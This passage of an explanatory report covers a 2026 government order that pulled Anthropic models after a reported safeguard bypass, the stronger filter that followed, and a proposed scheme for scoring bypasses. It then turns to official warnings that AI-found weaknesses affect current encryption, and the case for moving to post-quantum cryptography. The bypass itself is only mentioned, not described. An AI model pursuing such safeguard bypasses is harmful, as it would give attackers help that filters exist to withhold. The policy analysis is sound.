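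Users lost both models for almost three weeks. Security professionals warned that the order took a powerful tool from defenders while their adversaries kept advancing (Turner, *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*). Anthropic later told investors that it could face a similar order again, which could cause "significant reputational harm" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Nobody has published an estimate of the total harm.

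The order is known to have changed Anthropic's safeguards and its relations with the government. The company's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's AI testing centre had rejected the first fixes as inadequate. If so, the order probably produced a stronger filter than the company would have built on its own. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, and that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

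It is not known whether the order prevented an attack. The lack of a reported attack is only weak evidence that none occurred, since a foreign intelligence service would try to keep its use of the model secret.

The order was at least temporary, and officials lifted it after tests. But much of the testing could have been done before the release, without disrupting users. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government did test Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, says officials had dismissed the risks and so failed to hire the experts they would need, which left them with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

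An agreed standard for when to act on a bypass would have helped both sides. Anthropic noted afterwards that governments have no common standard, and proposed scoring each bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The company also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government reportedly settled its own voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Developers cannot plan around an unpublished framework, and Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear even which models this one covers.

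### The hurry to replace encryption

Banks, websites and armies protect their messages with mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems, but nobody has built one yet. Governments had therefore already begun moving slowly to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist such machines. On 2 December 2026, three American agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged the operators and suppliers of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch.

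*Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented this as the NSA disagreeing with the government, but the NSA had signed the joint statement too. The two messages are compatible because one is about how likely widespread attacks are now, while the other is addressed to the networks with the most to lose, which will take years to convert.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Britain's NCSC confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the research on next-generation encryption that Anthropic had published that week. Its technology chief would not name the affected algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The secrecy is reasonable because details would help attackers before defenders could respond. But without those details, a company cannot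 tell whether its own systems are affected. The NCSC had also learned of the discovery from its American partner, so its confirmation may not be fully independent.

The case for moving faster doesn't depend much on what the AI companies found, which remains secret. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Major technology companies joined the NSA's call, according to Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* (2026). Most organisations will have to replace their encryption anyway. In 2024 the White House estimated that this would cost American civilian agencies about $7 billion over ten years. Acting now adds only the cost of doing the work sooner, which is part of that sum. The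 new encryption would also protect against quantum computers, as well as against whatever the AI companies found.

Switching quickly also has risks. Engineers in a hurry may install the new software badly or cut off older equipment, and cryptographers have had less time to attack the new algorithms than the old ones. One precaution is to use an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both. It is too early to know whether the warnings have made anyone move faster, or whether anyone has exploited the discovery.

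Some of the possible harm is irreversible and may already have begun, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a way to break the encryption exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed adding the years that information must stay secret to the years that switching to new encryption will take. If the total is longer than the time until somebody can break the old encryption, some secrets will leak. An organisation that needs ten years of secrecy and five years to convert is already late if the break comes in 14 years. A shop that can convert in two years, and whose payment records are worthless to a thief after three, has much less reason to hurry than a hospital whose records stay sensitive for a patient's whole life.
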